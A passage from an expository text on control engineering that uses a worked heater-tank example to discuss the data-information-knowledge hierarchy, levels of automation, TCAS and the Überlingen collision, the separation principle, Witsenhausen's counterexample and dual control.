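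Some processing loses no information. Converting the reading to Fahrenheit loses none, and neither does calculating the estimate, because anyone who knows the prediction and the weights can work back from the estimate of +2 to the reading of +4. Replacing the thermometer's display with a lamp that lights up when the reading is above target does lose information. For the tank's variances, the lamp supplies exactly 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.28. This is more than half of what the full reading contained, but no program connected to the lamp can recover the rest.

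The inequality limits only what a step can get from the reading itself. The estimate is more accurate than the reading because it also uses the prediction, which is based on earlier readings and the model. Any later step can also bring in another source, such as a second thermometer, an operator's note about a delivery of cold water or, in a learned component, the examples used in training.

Ackoff and Shannon use "information" in conflicting senses. In Ackoff's hierarchy, a computer that calculates the average July temperature turns data into information. In Shannon's sense, the average contains at most as much information as the 31 daily temperatures, and it gives little indication of which day was hottest. The calculation is still useful because it answers the question someone asked.

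Frické calls Shannon's measure syntactic and Ackoff's information semantic, in that its meaning and truth count. The tank's half bit doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is information about the water's temperature, but the figure is 0.5 whether the thermometer reads +4 or −4, so it doesn't show which way to turn the knob. Shannon's sense is the safer starting point for checking a chain of control steps, because an engineer who thinks of processing as creating information may look for a solution in the software when the sensor is too coarse for the decision.

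### The case against the pyramid

The best-known attack on the hierarchy, Frické's *The knowledge pyramid* (2009), calls it unsound and methodologically undesirable. Frické's 2019 article sets out the arguments and the replies. One objection is to the idea that data, at the bottom of the pyramid, come before any theory. Getting from "the voltmeter's needle points to 2" to "the voltage is 2 volts" requires a theory of the instrument.

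The tank shows that the problem extends to the next level. Even with a calibrated thermometer, the controller could not get from +4 to an estimate of +2 without the model, which supplied the prediction, and the noise variance, which supplied the weight. Without them, an engineer reading 4 would have no reason to prefer an estimate of 4 to one of 2 or 0. The controller needed knowledge before it could have information. Tuomi, in *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, reverses the whole hierarchy for similar reasons, arguing that data emerge only after we have information, and information only after we have knowledge.

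Frické also argues that some information could never have come from data. If rattlesnakes A, B and C are dangerous, it does not follow that all rattlesnakes are. The tank's model is also a general statement, since it is supposed to hold in every minute, including those that nobody has measured. It depends on the engineer's prior assumption that the heater's effect is proportional to its setting, and the measurements in the small experiment only supplied the value b = 1.12. The Moscow glossary describes abstraction similarly, as using part of the data and adding new information that does not follow from them.

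This argument is correct, but it undermines engineering less than it seems to, because control engineers do not believe that a fitted model follows logically from the data. They fit a model, test it on other measurements and state the conditions under which they trust it. The argument does apply to anyone who expects a large enough archive to yield a model by itself.

The step from information to know-how is another weak point. People who can ride a bicycle cannot state what they know, so it is unclear what information could be processed into that skill. Frické addresses this by restricting knowledge to explicit statements, some of which are rules, such as "if the thermostat is set lower, the room will become cooler". This works well for a controller written by hand but less well for a network trained on a skilled operator's logbook, because the network can store part of the operator's skill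 as weights that nobody can read as rules.

Frické objects on practical grounds that the pyramid encourages people to collect data in the hope that they will one day become information. He quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's story of a man who wrote down everything he could observe and left the collection to the Royal Society, where it was of no use to science. Frické would start with a question and collect data to answer it.

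Defenders of the hierarchy have mostly given up some of its claims to keep the rest. According to Frické, Murray Jennex calls the pyramid an artefact of how organisations manage knowledge, not a description of reality. Organisations look for the knowledge they need for specific tasks, and the levels help them organise the search. Anett Hoppe and colleagues would drop wisdom as too imprecise and keep the other three levels. Van Meter criticises the pyramid but reformulates it instead of abandoning it. Most writing on information systems uses the hierarchy's terms, so getting rid of them is hardly realistic.

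Jennex's reply fits the tank while its controller is running. The model and the variances stay fixed, and the controller turns each reading into an estimate and then a heater setting, roughly in the order of the pyramid. The reply doesn't explain where the model and the variances came from. Someone had to choose the form of the model, fit it to old measurements and compare the thermometer with a better one. Data and knowledge therefore depend on each other, but at different times.

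Haas (2024), in *Re-Visiting the Revised Knowledge Pyramid*, warns that combining the two directions may lead one back to the idea that the senses supply some data directly, without prior knowledge. A control engineer doesn't need that idea. The better thermometer also needed calibrating, and the engineer can trace the records back as far as the decision requires.

### What the pyramid is used for at Fermilab

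Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, accelerates protons to produce beams of neutrinos and muons. Its control system manages more than 500,000 devices, set points and readbacks, 30,000 of which are accessible only through infrastructure that is over 50 years old. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to prepare this system for machine learning and uses the pyramid to describe how complex an automation is.

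In the paper's diagram, the step from data to information includes calculations of physical quantities and alarms that go off when a value crosses a minimum or maximum. The step to knowledge includes models that combine physics with measurements, and a script that keeps the beam centred. The step to wisdom involves predicting future machine states, finding the root causes of faults, suggesting remedies and using experience to steer towards a desired outcome. Most of Fermilab's current automations work at the levels of data and information, and higher-level decisions still rely heavily on operators and experts. To detect anomalies, the laboratory mainly uses fixed warning and alarm thresholds, the most rudimentary of the methods the paper lists.

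In the control room, automatic controllers commonly cope with disturbances as long as conditions stay within a range that experts have defined. When the machine drifts out of that range, an expert has to scan the beam, analyse the measurements and enter new settings. As in the tank example, the automatic loop uses the model, and a person notices when the model no longer fits and replaces it.

Miceli and colleagues also rate the automations on an autonomy scale from NIST, the American standards institute, which runs from 0 (constant human involvement) to 4 (very little). Most are at Level 1 or below. Level 0 includes operators changing a magnet's current by hand, and Level 1 includes scripts that tune equipment to target values. Beam scans that optimise settings as they run would be Level 2, but these have largely remained in development under expert supervision.

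The two scales measure different things. An automation's level in the pyramid shows how much the machine has to work out, but not whether a person has to act on the result. An alarm threshold, for example, is near the bottom of the pyramid and needs the same processing whether it rings a bell for a person to respond to or cuts off the beam automatically.

The plan is most useful in what it says about the data themselves. Miceli and colleagues want every data point to have a defined calibration, measurement uncertainty, time and format, along with a record of what the accelerator was doing at that moment. Fermilab currently uses at least five time-stamping methods. If two signals are time-stamped by different methods, a learning program may find a false delay between them or miss a real connection. The tank's worn thermometer shows why the uncertainty must be recorded too, since a wrong noise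 variance made its reading worse than useless.

How good the data must be depends on the decision. In the authors' example, an operator watches the fluid level in a cooling tank to decide when to send a technician to refill it. With a reading every ten minutes, a few missing values or a timestamp a minute off will make no difference over days or weeks, but an error of 12 hours could lead to refilling too early. A fast feedback loop using the same readings would have much stricter requirements. Frické similarly advises beginning with the question, and the plan's procedure for building a dataset starts with selecting a problem and includes a warning that many problems do not need machine learning.

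According to the plan, automating more will require experts to formalise their practices so that developers can turn them into methods that work at the levels of knowledge and wisdom. Fermilab's "wisdom" consists largely of prediction and diagnosis, which Ackoff, who proposed the pyramid these levels come from, could have called knowledge or understanding. He used "wisdom" for matters of values, so the plan mostly doesn't contradict his view that wisdom could never be assigned to machines. Some of the expertise may be as hard to put into words as riding a bicycle, but that is a practical obstacle, and developers may get around part of it by learning from records of what the experts did.

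Values do come into one of the plan's examples, a future system that would keep beam losses low in the Booster, one of the accelerators, while maximising beam power. Beam data can show how many particles each setting would lose, but when the two aims conflict, someone has to choose how much extra loss the software should accept for a given gain in power, just as the tank's designer chose the 2 in x² + 2u².

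## Decision and execution: models of the whole chain

Once someone has decided how much beam loss is acceptable for a given gain in power, software can compare settings for the Booster and pick one. A decision here is a choice among options by a criterion. GOST has no entry for decisions in control, but it defines a criterion of effectiveness as a ratio that shows how far an activity has achieved its goal and that depends on the actions taken.

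### From assessment to command

The tank's controller estimates that the water is 2 degrees too warm. Suppose it can leave the heater alone, turn it down by 1 or turn it down by 2. Its criterion is the cost of this minute plus the cost of the deviation it expects a minute later:

- u = 0 costs 4 + 4 = 8
- u = −1 costs 6 + 1 = 7
- u = −2 costs 12 + 0 = 12

Uncertainty about the temperature adds the same amount to all three totals, so −1 wins.

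"The water is 2 degrees too warm" is an assessment, because it describes the state of the plant without specifying an action. Picking −1 over the other two options is a decision. The −1 is a recommendation if the computer displays it to an operator, who must act on it for it to have any effect, and a command if the computer sends it to the heater, where it takes effect without human action.

An order to a person is harder to classify. A foreman who tells the operator to turn the heater down has authority, but the heater's setting doesn't change until the operator acts. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) describes command as a relationship in which a superior plans and a subordinate executes, which covers both the foreman's order and the signal to the heater. But an engineer has to distinguish the two to find out whether a system can run without people.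 "Instruction" is a better word for the foreman's order, which is binding but still depends on somebody carrying it out.

A designer can make a controller's decisions in advance. For the tank, the designer can work out once, from the model and the cost function, that the best adjustment is half the estimated deviation. This rule covers every estimate the program might produce, so each minute the program only multiplies the estimated deviation by one half instead of comparing options.

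### The stage models side by side

GOST divides the control function of an industrial system into four parts: obtaining information about the plant, evaluating it, selecting control actions and implementing them. The general definition of control in its appendix starts with evaluation, so it also covers someone who acts on figures supplied by others.

The American fighter pilot John Boyd introduced a similar sequence in the 1970s: observe, orient, decide, act. *Appropriate automation*, a 2014 article in Control Engineering, calls it very close to the engineer's loop of sensing, deciding and actuating. The two differ most at "orient", which for Boyd included everything in a pilot's experience and background that shapes how the pilot sees a situation.

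Human factors researchers most often use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Its stages are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had used three dimensions, one of which combined acquiring and integrating information.

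Computer scientists arrived at much the same list in the early 2000s, when IBM promoted "autonomic computing", meaning computer systems that manage themselves. For example, a program monitors a web service, analyses why responses have slowed, plans to add two servers and executes the plan. All four steps use shared knowledge, such as past loads and the limits set by the owner.

| Soviet standard | Boyd | Four-stage model | Autonomic computing | The tank |
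|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Observe | Information acquisition | Monitor | Read +4 |
| Evaluate it | Orient | Information analysis | Analyse | Estimate +2 |
| Select actions | Decide | Decision and action selection | Plan | Choose −1 |
| Implement them | Act | Action implementation | Execute | Turn the heater down by 1 |

Only the autonomic loop has a separate component for knowledge, although the tank's controller also uses stored knowledge at every step between the reading and the command.

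The command in the last row of the table, "Turn the heater down by 1", may start a second loop, in which the heater's electronics measure the current and adjust it until the power is right. Baker and colleagues propose the same nesting for spacecraft, with an outer loop around each control loop to determine what needs doing while the inner loop does it. They illustrate the difference between the two loops with a robotic vacuum cleaner. The machine already vacuums, and autonomy replaces the person who told it when and where.

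None of the four models has a stage for choosing the goal. Control Engineering's article concludes that a fully automated system cannot exist, because every system serves some human purpose. This is true of choosing the purpose, but the article also counts any selection of an action as induction, which it says machines cannot yet do. That claim has proved wrong, since even fitting b = 1.12 to two measurements is a small piece of induction.

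### Ten levels of automation

A stage can also be partly automated. The best-known scale for this comes from a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the form that later writers usually quote, the levels are:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
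4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program selects to.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the tank's operator is on the phone, the heater stays where it is at level 5, but at level 6 it goes down by 1 once the time for a veto has passed. The computer's output has changed from a recommendation to a command, although the screen may look almost the same. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the computer tells the person afterwards, so the level numbers don't measure a single quantity.

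Parasuraman and colleagues gave each of their four stages its own level of automation, so their model distinguishes more cases than the split between automatic and automated does. Even if each stage is either fully manual or fully automatic, there are 16 combinations. One is manual control, one is automatic control, and the Russian term "automated" covers the other fourteen.

Those fourteen can behave very differently. Suppose an automatic step takes 1 second and a human step takes 30. A chain of four human steps then takes two minutes, and automating any three of them cuts this to 33 seconds. On most days that would be a great improvement, but the Spanish voltage cascade took only 24 seconds. When time is short, one manual step can cancel most of the benefit of automating the others.

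The four-stage model works better as a list of what has to get done than as a guide to how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens there. The stages may also be too coarse. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, having people and a computer draw up options together had a different effect from automating the choice among them, yet both belong to the third stage.

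### Why skilled people skip steps

*Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) models decisions in the control rooms of industrial plants as a decision ladder with two sides. Going up the left side, an operator notices that something needs attention, gathers observations and identifies the state of the plant. At the top, the operator weighs what that state means for the plant's goals. Going down the right side, the operator defines a task, works out a procedure and carries it out.

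Someone facing an unfamiliar fault may have to work through every step of the ladder, but experienced operators usually skip the upper steps. For example, the tank's operator sees the tanker of cold water arrive and turns the heater up without estimating a temperature or comparing costs. The ladder is useful because it shows which steps such a shortcut leaves out.

Shortcuts also make the definition of a decision harder to apply. In the recognition-primed decision model, experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type and take the first action that looks workable, perhaps without ever comparing two options. Naikar, in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, finds several similarities between this account and Rasmussen's. The definition can still apply if the comparison happened earlier, during years of practice, just as the tank's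 designer compared options before the program ran. But an operator often cannot say which options practice ruled out, whereas the designer can produce the calculation.

Some machines also take shortcuts, going from the reading to the action without an estimate in between. The crude rule u = −y does this, and a network trained on an operator's logbook can too. Such shortcuts skip the step at which a bad reading might be noticed. If the thermometer has shown exactly 4 for ten minutes, an operator who asks what state the tank is in may notice, but one who has only learned that 4 means "down by 1" will keep turning the knob.

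### One advisory, flown by hand or by autopilot

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners clearly separates the third and fourth stages. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any is on a collision course. It first issues a traffic advisory, the spoken words "traffic, traffic", which is an assessment. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", which is a recommendation. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

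According to Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, TCAS assesses the threat by extrapolating the current flight path and does not account for a climbing aircraft being about to level off, so it can warn of a collision that would not have happened. In a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, 65% of advisories were to level off. Airbus addresses this with the flight guidance computer, which, unlike TCAS, has the target altitude. If a traffic advisory occurs when the aircraft is close to that altitude, the computer slows the climb or descent early enough to prevent a resolution advisory.

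In the standard procedure, a resolution advisory has no effect until the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the aircraft into the green band on the vertical speed scale. On suitably equipped Airbus aircraft, the pilot can leave the autopilot on, and it aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside that band. The manoeuvre starts within 3 to 5 seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. In September 2021, about a third of the A320 family and of A330s flew with this function enabled. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, the pilots' association IFALPA wants both manual and autopilot responses to remain available.

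There is a strong case for automating execution. Airbus reports that crews in the Eurocontrol study reacted correctly to 58.7% of advisories. In another 29.8% of cases they changed course but fell short of the target, and in the rest they did nothing, overreacted or sometimes did the opposite. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, which demand the most from a pilot, only 33.7% of responses were correct. The measured compliance rate depends heavily on when it is taken. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* counts only 38% of advisories as followed, but reports a markedly higher share 12 seconds after the advisory.

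On more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews kept the autopilot on for 91% of the advisories they received. Airbus takes this as a sign of their confidence. The 91% doesn't measure how well the aircraft then flew the manoeuvre, so it isn't comparable with the 58.7%. Better evidence comes from a trial in Toulouse, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, in which automatic responses began within four seconds.

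TCAS obtains the same data, makes the same calculation and selects the same manoeuvre in both kinds of aircraft, so formally only the fourth stage differs. In practice, part of the third stage also changes, because a pilot flying by hand has to decide to follow the instruction, whereas an aircraft with the autopilot engaged will climb or descend unless the pilot decides to intervene. On the scale of ten levels, this raises the automation from level 4 to about level 6 or 7.

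Automating the last step also doesn't help an aircraft whose earlier steps are switched off. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found aircraft flying daily in core European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories, so their crews would get at most an assessment.

### Überlingen: two decisions and one pair of hands

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 approached each other at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, both under Zurich air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the events to the second.

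| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | Zurich begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend". The crew starts down about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb, climb". In the same second, the crew starts down |
| 21:35:03 | | Zurich repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
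| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the TCAS advisory, the copilot pointed out that it was an instruction to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the column, then pushed it forward again after the controller's second call.

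The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the Zurich controller, and both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet when they collided. Either plan would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, they would have passed about 1,110 feet apart vertically, although the BFU found that the controller had spoken too late to guarantee the prescribed separation. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, the gap would have been larger.

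A diagram of a single chain cannot show this, because two chains were running, one through the controller's radar screen and one through the TCAS units. Each had its own assessment and decision, and the two chains met at the execution step, in the Tupolev's cockpit. The controller was outside the TCAS chain, and the Boeing's crew told Zurich about its descent only 13 seconds before the impact.

FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's description of TCAS as "a semi-automatic system" whose philosophy allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. The advisory is technically a recommendation, since the pilot has to carry it out, but pilots are meant to treat it as an instruction. The rules of the time were unclear on this. DW reported that after the crash, European officials insisted that pilots had to follow the onboard system, while Russian officials expected their pilots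 to consider both TCAS and the controller and then decide. Among the systemic causes, the BFU lists incomplete and partly contradictory regulations and procedures, a failure of what GOST calls organisational support. It also blames the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating, for years, the practice of one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

An autopilot that flies TCAS advisories might not have saved the Tupolev. The crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that TCAS issued its advisory, because they were already acting on the controller's instruction. Automatic execution helps most when a crew is slow or imprecise, and less when the crew has a reason to do something else. Only a rule about priority settles that second case.

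### Does the chain close into a loop?

The diagrams of Boyd and of autonomic computing show the chain as a loop, and people now routinely call a clerk who checks a computer's output a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), whose title is modelled on "greenwashing", argues that people should stop using the phrase because it suggests safety without specifying what the person does, and because it poorly describes the decision systems now used in public offices and businesses.

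Their argument starts from two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting any action. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to actuators, so the path returns to where it began. Wilson and colleagues find no such return path in decision systems, because the information comes from many places and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to each of them.

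For a single case, this is often right. Suppose a lender's software combines an applicant's salary, address and payment history and recommends a refusal, which a clerk confirms. The refusal changes nothing at the employer or the credit bureau that supplied the data, so no later reading will reveal a mistake. If the lender refuses 40 of 100 applicants, and 30 of those 40 would have repaid, its records will show how the 60 approved loans turned out but not that those 30 would have repaid. The tank's controller can correct a bad adjustment after the next reading, but the lender's clerk has to catch a mistaken refusal before it goes out.

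However, the requirement that outcomes return to each source is stricter than control theory's. The tank's heater affects the thermometer only by changing the water, which changes the next reading. FBSwiki's definition of feedback requires only that two systems influence each other, and many administrative systems meet it when viewed across many cases. A tax office that picks returns for audit by a risk score will train next year's score on this year's audits. If it rarely audits restaurants, it will find little fraud in restaurants and may audit them even less. This is a feedback loop, even if nobody designed it as one. Planning in a Soviet factory was a loop by design, since managers compared output with the plan and corrected the difference.

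Baker and colleagues go to the other extreme and find control loops everywhere, including in customer surveys and in parents who ask their children for updates. A survey works as feedback only if its results reach someone who can still change the next decision. The tank meets this condition every minute. The lender meets it after a year or two for approved loans, but never for refused ones unless it approves a few doubtful applicants at random to see whether they repay.

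Wilson and colleagues accept one kind of loop in learning systems, in which people correct a model's outputs and the model improves, but they add that such loops are built for learning, not oversight. For example, if a clerk's corrections go into next month's training data, they may improve the software without helping an applicant who was refused this morning.

The label also has legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a decision can lose them when a clerk is added. Under GOST's definitions, adding the clerk also turns an automatic process into an automated one, even if the clerk approves every refusal within two seconds. An applicant who can appeal and have someone reopen the file with new evidence has a return path whether or not a clerk took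 part in the original decision.

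## When sensing, estimating and deciding can be designed separately

The stage models all show the chain as a row of boxes, and companies tend to divide the work the same way. One team makes the thermometer accurate, another writes the estimator and a third works out the control rule. But parts that work well separately don't necessarily make a good controller. For example, a team responsible only for noise might average the last ten readings, which cuts the variance of the thermometer's noise from 2 to 0.2. But the average reflects the water's temperature several minutes ago, so a heater that responds to it will act too late and overshoot.

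The assumption that the chain can be divided into steps that are designed separately therefore needs justification. Control theory has a theorem that justifies it under a short list of conditions, and engineers know a good deal about what happens when one of those conditions fails.

### The separation principle

Under the separation principle, the best possible controller consists of the best estimator followed by the best decision rule, and a designer can work out each without knowing the other. The version that covers the tank has these conditions:

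- The dynamics are linear and the designer knows them.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian (normally distributed).
- A single decision-maker chooses every action and remembers all past readings and actions.

Engineers call a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise an LQG problem. With a single decision-maker, such problems also have a stronger property called certainty equivalence, which means the controller can treat its estimate as exact and use the rule that would be best with a perfect thermometer.

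The tank shows why this works. The true deviation is the estimate plus an error. The controller's prediction accounts exactly for its own heater adjustments, so turning the heater down shifts the actual and predicted temperatures by the same amount. After the next reading, the error has a variance of 1 whether the adjustment was 1 degree or 50. Since no action can change the accuracy of the next estimate, the controller can choose each action based only on its effect on the water.

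The general proof is harder than this suggests. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, trace the difficulty to a circular dependence between the control and the observations. Some early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear control rule makes the signals in the loop non-Gaussian. Mathematicians are still proving the principle for more kinds of systems. *A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2025) adds a class of linear systems whose equations include both the state and an average of it.

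*The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) points out that the estimator needs an accurate copy of the commands that go out, a requirement that is easy to miss in practice. An automatic controller has this copy, but an advisory system may not. Suppose the screen recommends −1 and the operator leaves the knob alone. An estimator that assumes the operator complied will predict a deviation of +1 for the next minute, when the best prediction is +2. An advisory system therefore has to record what operators did as well as what it recommended.

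Outside LQG problems, a single decision-maker can still separate estimating from deciding, but the estimator has to pass on more than one number. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the general form. The estimator turns all past data into a probability for each possible state, and the decision rule maps those probabilities to an action, with no loss of performance. Suppose a pipe in the tank cracks at 6 degrees above target, and the estimate is 2 degrees above target. The chance that the water is already hot enough to crack the pipe is about 1 in 30,000 if the variance is 1 and about 1 in 6 if the variance is 16, but a decision rule that receives only the 2-degree estimate can't tell these cases apart.

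### The tank's best rule

To find the best rule, suppose that an estimated deviation of 1 degree will eventually cost p, on top of what the noise costs anyway. Because the cost is quadratic, a deviation of 3 degrees costs 9p. Starting from 1 degree, the controller pays 1 for this minute's deviation and 2u² for the heater, and is left with a deviation of 1 + u:

p = 1 + 2u² + p(1 + u)²

The value of u that makes the right-hand side smallest is −p/(2 + p). Putting it back into the equation gives p² = p + 2, so p = 2 and u = −0.5. The best rule is therefore

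u = −0.5 × estimate

The reading of +4 gave an estimate of +2, which leads to an action of −1. Planning only one minute ahead would have given −2/3, because it leaves out the penalty for any deviation remaining after that.

The average cost follows from the variances. Each minute the heater removes half of the estimated deviation, and the next reading moves the estimate by a random amount with a variance of 1. If S is the variance of the estimate, then S = S/4 + 1, so S = 4/3. The variance of the water temperature is S plus the variance of the estimation error, or 4/3 + 1 = 7/3. The variance of the heater adjustment is ¼ × 4/3 = 1/3. The average cost is therefore 7/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 3 per minute. With a perfect thermometer it would be 2, so the thermometer's errors add exactly 1 per minute.

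Without the estimator, the same rule acts on the raw reading, so u = −0.5y. The next deviation is ½x − ½v + w, and its variance X satisfies X = X/4 + ½ + 1, which gives X = 2. The heater's variance is ¼ × (2 + 2) = 1, and the average cost is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The water stays closer to its target than it did with the estimator. The extra cost comes from the heater, whose variance has tripled because it responds to the thermometer's errors.

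The factor 0.5 was the right one for an estimate, and nobody has to keep it for a raw reading. For a direct rule u = −g·y, the same calculation gives

average cost = (1 + 2g²)² / (g(2 − g)) + 4g²

This is lowest near g = 0.29, at about 3.09.

| Rule | Variance of the temperature | Variance of the heater adjustment | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x, with a perfect thermometer | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
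| u = −0.5 × estimate | 2.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| u = −0.29y | 2.36 | 0.37 | 3.09 |
| u = −0.5y | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| u = −y | 3.00 | 5.00 | 13.00 |

So an engineer who had never heard of estimators could try different values of g and end up within 3% of the best possible cost. An afternoon of trials would probably show that 0.29 beats 0.5. The difference between 0.29 and 0.25, which gives a cost of 3.14, hardly matters, and the random disturbances would hide it unless the engineer ran each setting for roughly three weeks.

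Even the remaining 3% is not really due to having an explicit estimate. Once the estimator has settled down, a little algebra turns the best controller into

u = 0.25 × (previous u) − 0.25y

This rule contains no estimate, but it sends the same commands and has a cost of exactly 3. The −0.29y rule fell short because it had no memory. Designers can use the separation principle to find a good controller, but the finished program doesn't have to contain the separate steps. Keeping them is still useful in practice. For example, an operator can compare an estimate of +2 with a second thermometer, whereas the 0.25s don't correspond to anything measurable.

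### Two controllers and no logbook

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but with two decision-makers who do not share what they know. In the version given by Lu and Li (2026) in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, a quantity starts at a random value x₀ with a standard deviation of σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁, at a cost of k²u₁². The second controller can shift the result at no cost, but sees it only through noise with a variance of 1 and never learns x₀. The square of the remaining deviation is added to the cost.

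The classic case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2, so each squared unit of movement by the first controller adds 0.04 to the cost. If the first controller does nothing, the second must estimate a quantity with variance 25 through noise with variance 1, and the average cost is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the first controller cancels the whole deviation, the average cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. No linear rule in between brings the average cost below 0.96.

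Witsenhausen found a nonlinear rule that does much better. The first controller moves the quantity to +5 if it started above zero and to −5 if it started below, at an average cost of about 0.40. The second controller might then measure 5.8 or −4.3, but since the quantity can only be at +5 or −5, it subtracts whichever value is nearer to the measurement. It picks the wrong value only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, about once in 3.5 million cases, so the total cost stays at about 0.40.

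The first controller's action therefore also works as a message. According to *Joint Communication and Control* (2024), linear rules use more control power and still leave the second controller with a complicated message, whereas the two-point rule produces easily distinguished signals. More elaborate rules reduce the cost further. In *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), a numerical search reached a cost of 0.16692462, just below the earlier record of 0.1670790.

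Lu and Li have now proved exactly when linear rules stop being optimal, which had been unknown for decades. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is always optimal. For σ = 5, their formula gives a boundary of about k = 1.98, far above the classic case's k = 0.2. Below the boundary, the first controller's best rule is so irregular that no finite set of polynomial pieces can describe it exactly. A staircase with finitely many steps is therefore never exactly optimal, although the difference in cost may be tiny.

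The separation principle fails here because the second controller doesn't have the first one's information. If it had x₀ and u₁, it could remove the whole deviation without penalty. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that a fast and perfectly reliable channel between the controllers makes linear rules optimal again. Linear rules are also optimal under a worst-case objective. This led the control theorist John Doyle to ask whether the example was relevant. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) argues that it is, because the core difficulty remains when the controllers have an external channel. It also shows that rules with discrete steps can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor when the noise is bounded, or when an adversary chooses the disturbances.

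Few plant operators would signal to the next shift by setting the water to +5 or −5, because writing in a logbook is much simpler. But separate decision-makers are a real problem, as in the collision over Überlingen.

### Actions that also serve to learn

The separation principle also assumes that the designer knows how the plant responds to its inputs. If this is partly unknown, an action both moves the plant and shows how it responds. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control in 1960. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) describes it as a trade-off between short-term control objectives and actions that promote learning.

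Suppose an electrician has repaired the tank's heater and may have reversed the connection, so that its strength b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A certainty-equivalent controller uses the average, 0, as if it were the true value of b. The heater then appears to have no effect, so the controller sets its input u to 0. With u = 0, the readings contain no information about b, so the estimate stays at 0 and the disturbances add up uncorrected.

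A controller that takes learning into account would test the heater, for example by turning it up by 4 while the water is on target and checking which way the temperature moves. The next reading will be near +4 or −4, with a typical error of 2 degrees, so the controller will get the direction wrong about one time in 44. The test adds a penalty of 32 for heater effort and about another 32 while the controller brings the water back. Leaving the heater alone leads to a larger total penalty within about a quarter of an hour.

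Exact solutions to dual control problems are rare, because the controller has to plan for everything it might learn later. Rantzer derives one for systems with a single input, in which an opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The controller already knows how the plant behaves without input, and only the input's effect is unknown. That effect is harder to learn because the controller has to use the input to observe it. The best policy adds a random component to the action so that the controller learns more from the response, then switches to certainty equivalence once there are enough data. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit solution for a problem in which the sign of the input's effect is unknown, as with the rewired heater.

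A control objective can reward exploration without the designer adding an extra term for it. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) considers a plant whose best operating point is unknown. The expected squared distance from that point is the sum of the squared distance from the current best guess and the uncertainty of that guess. A controller that minimises this sum will sometimes accept a worse position now if doing so makes the guess more accurate.

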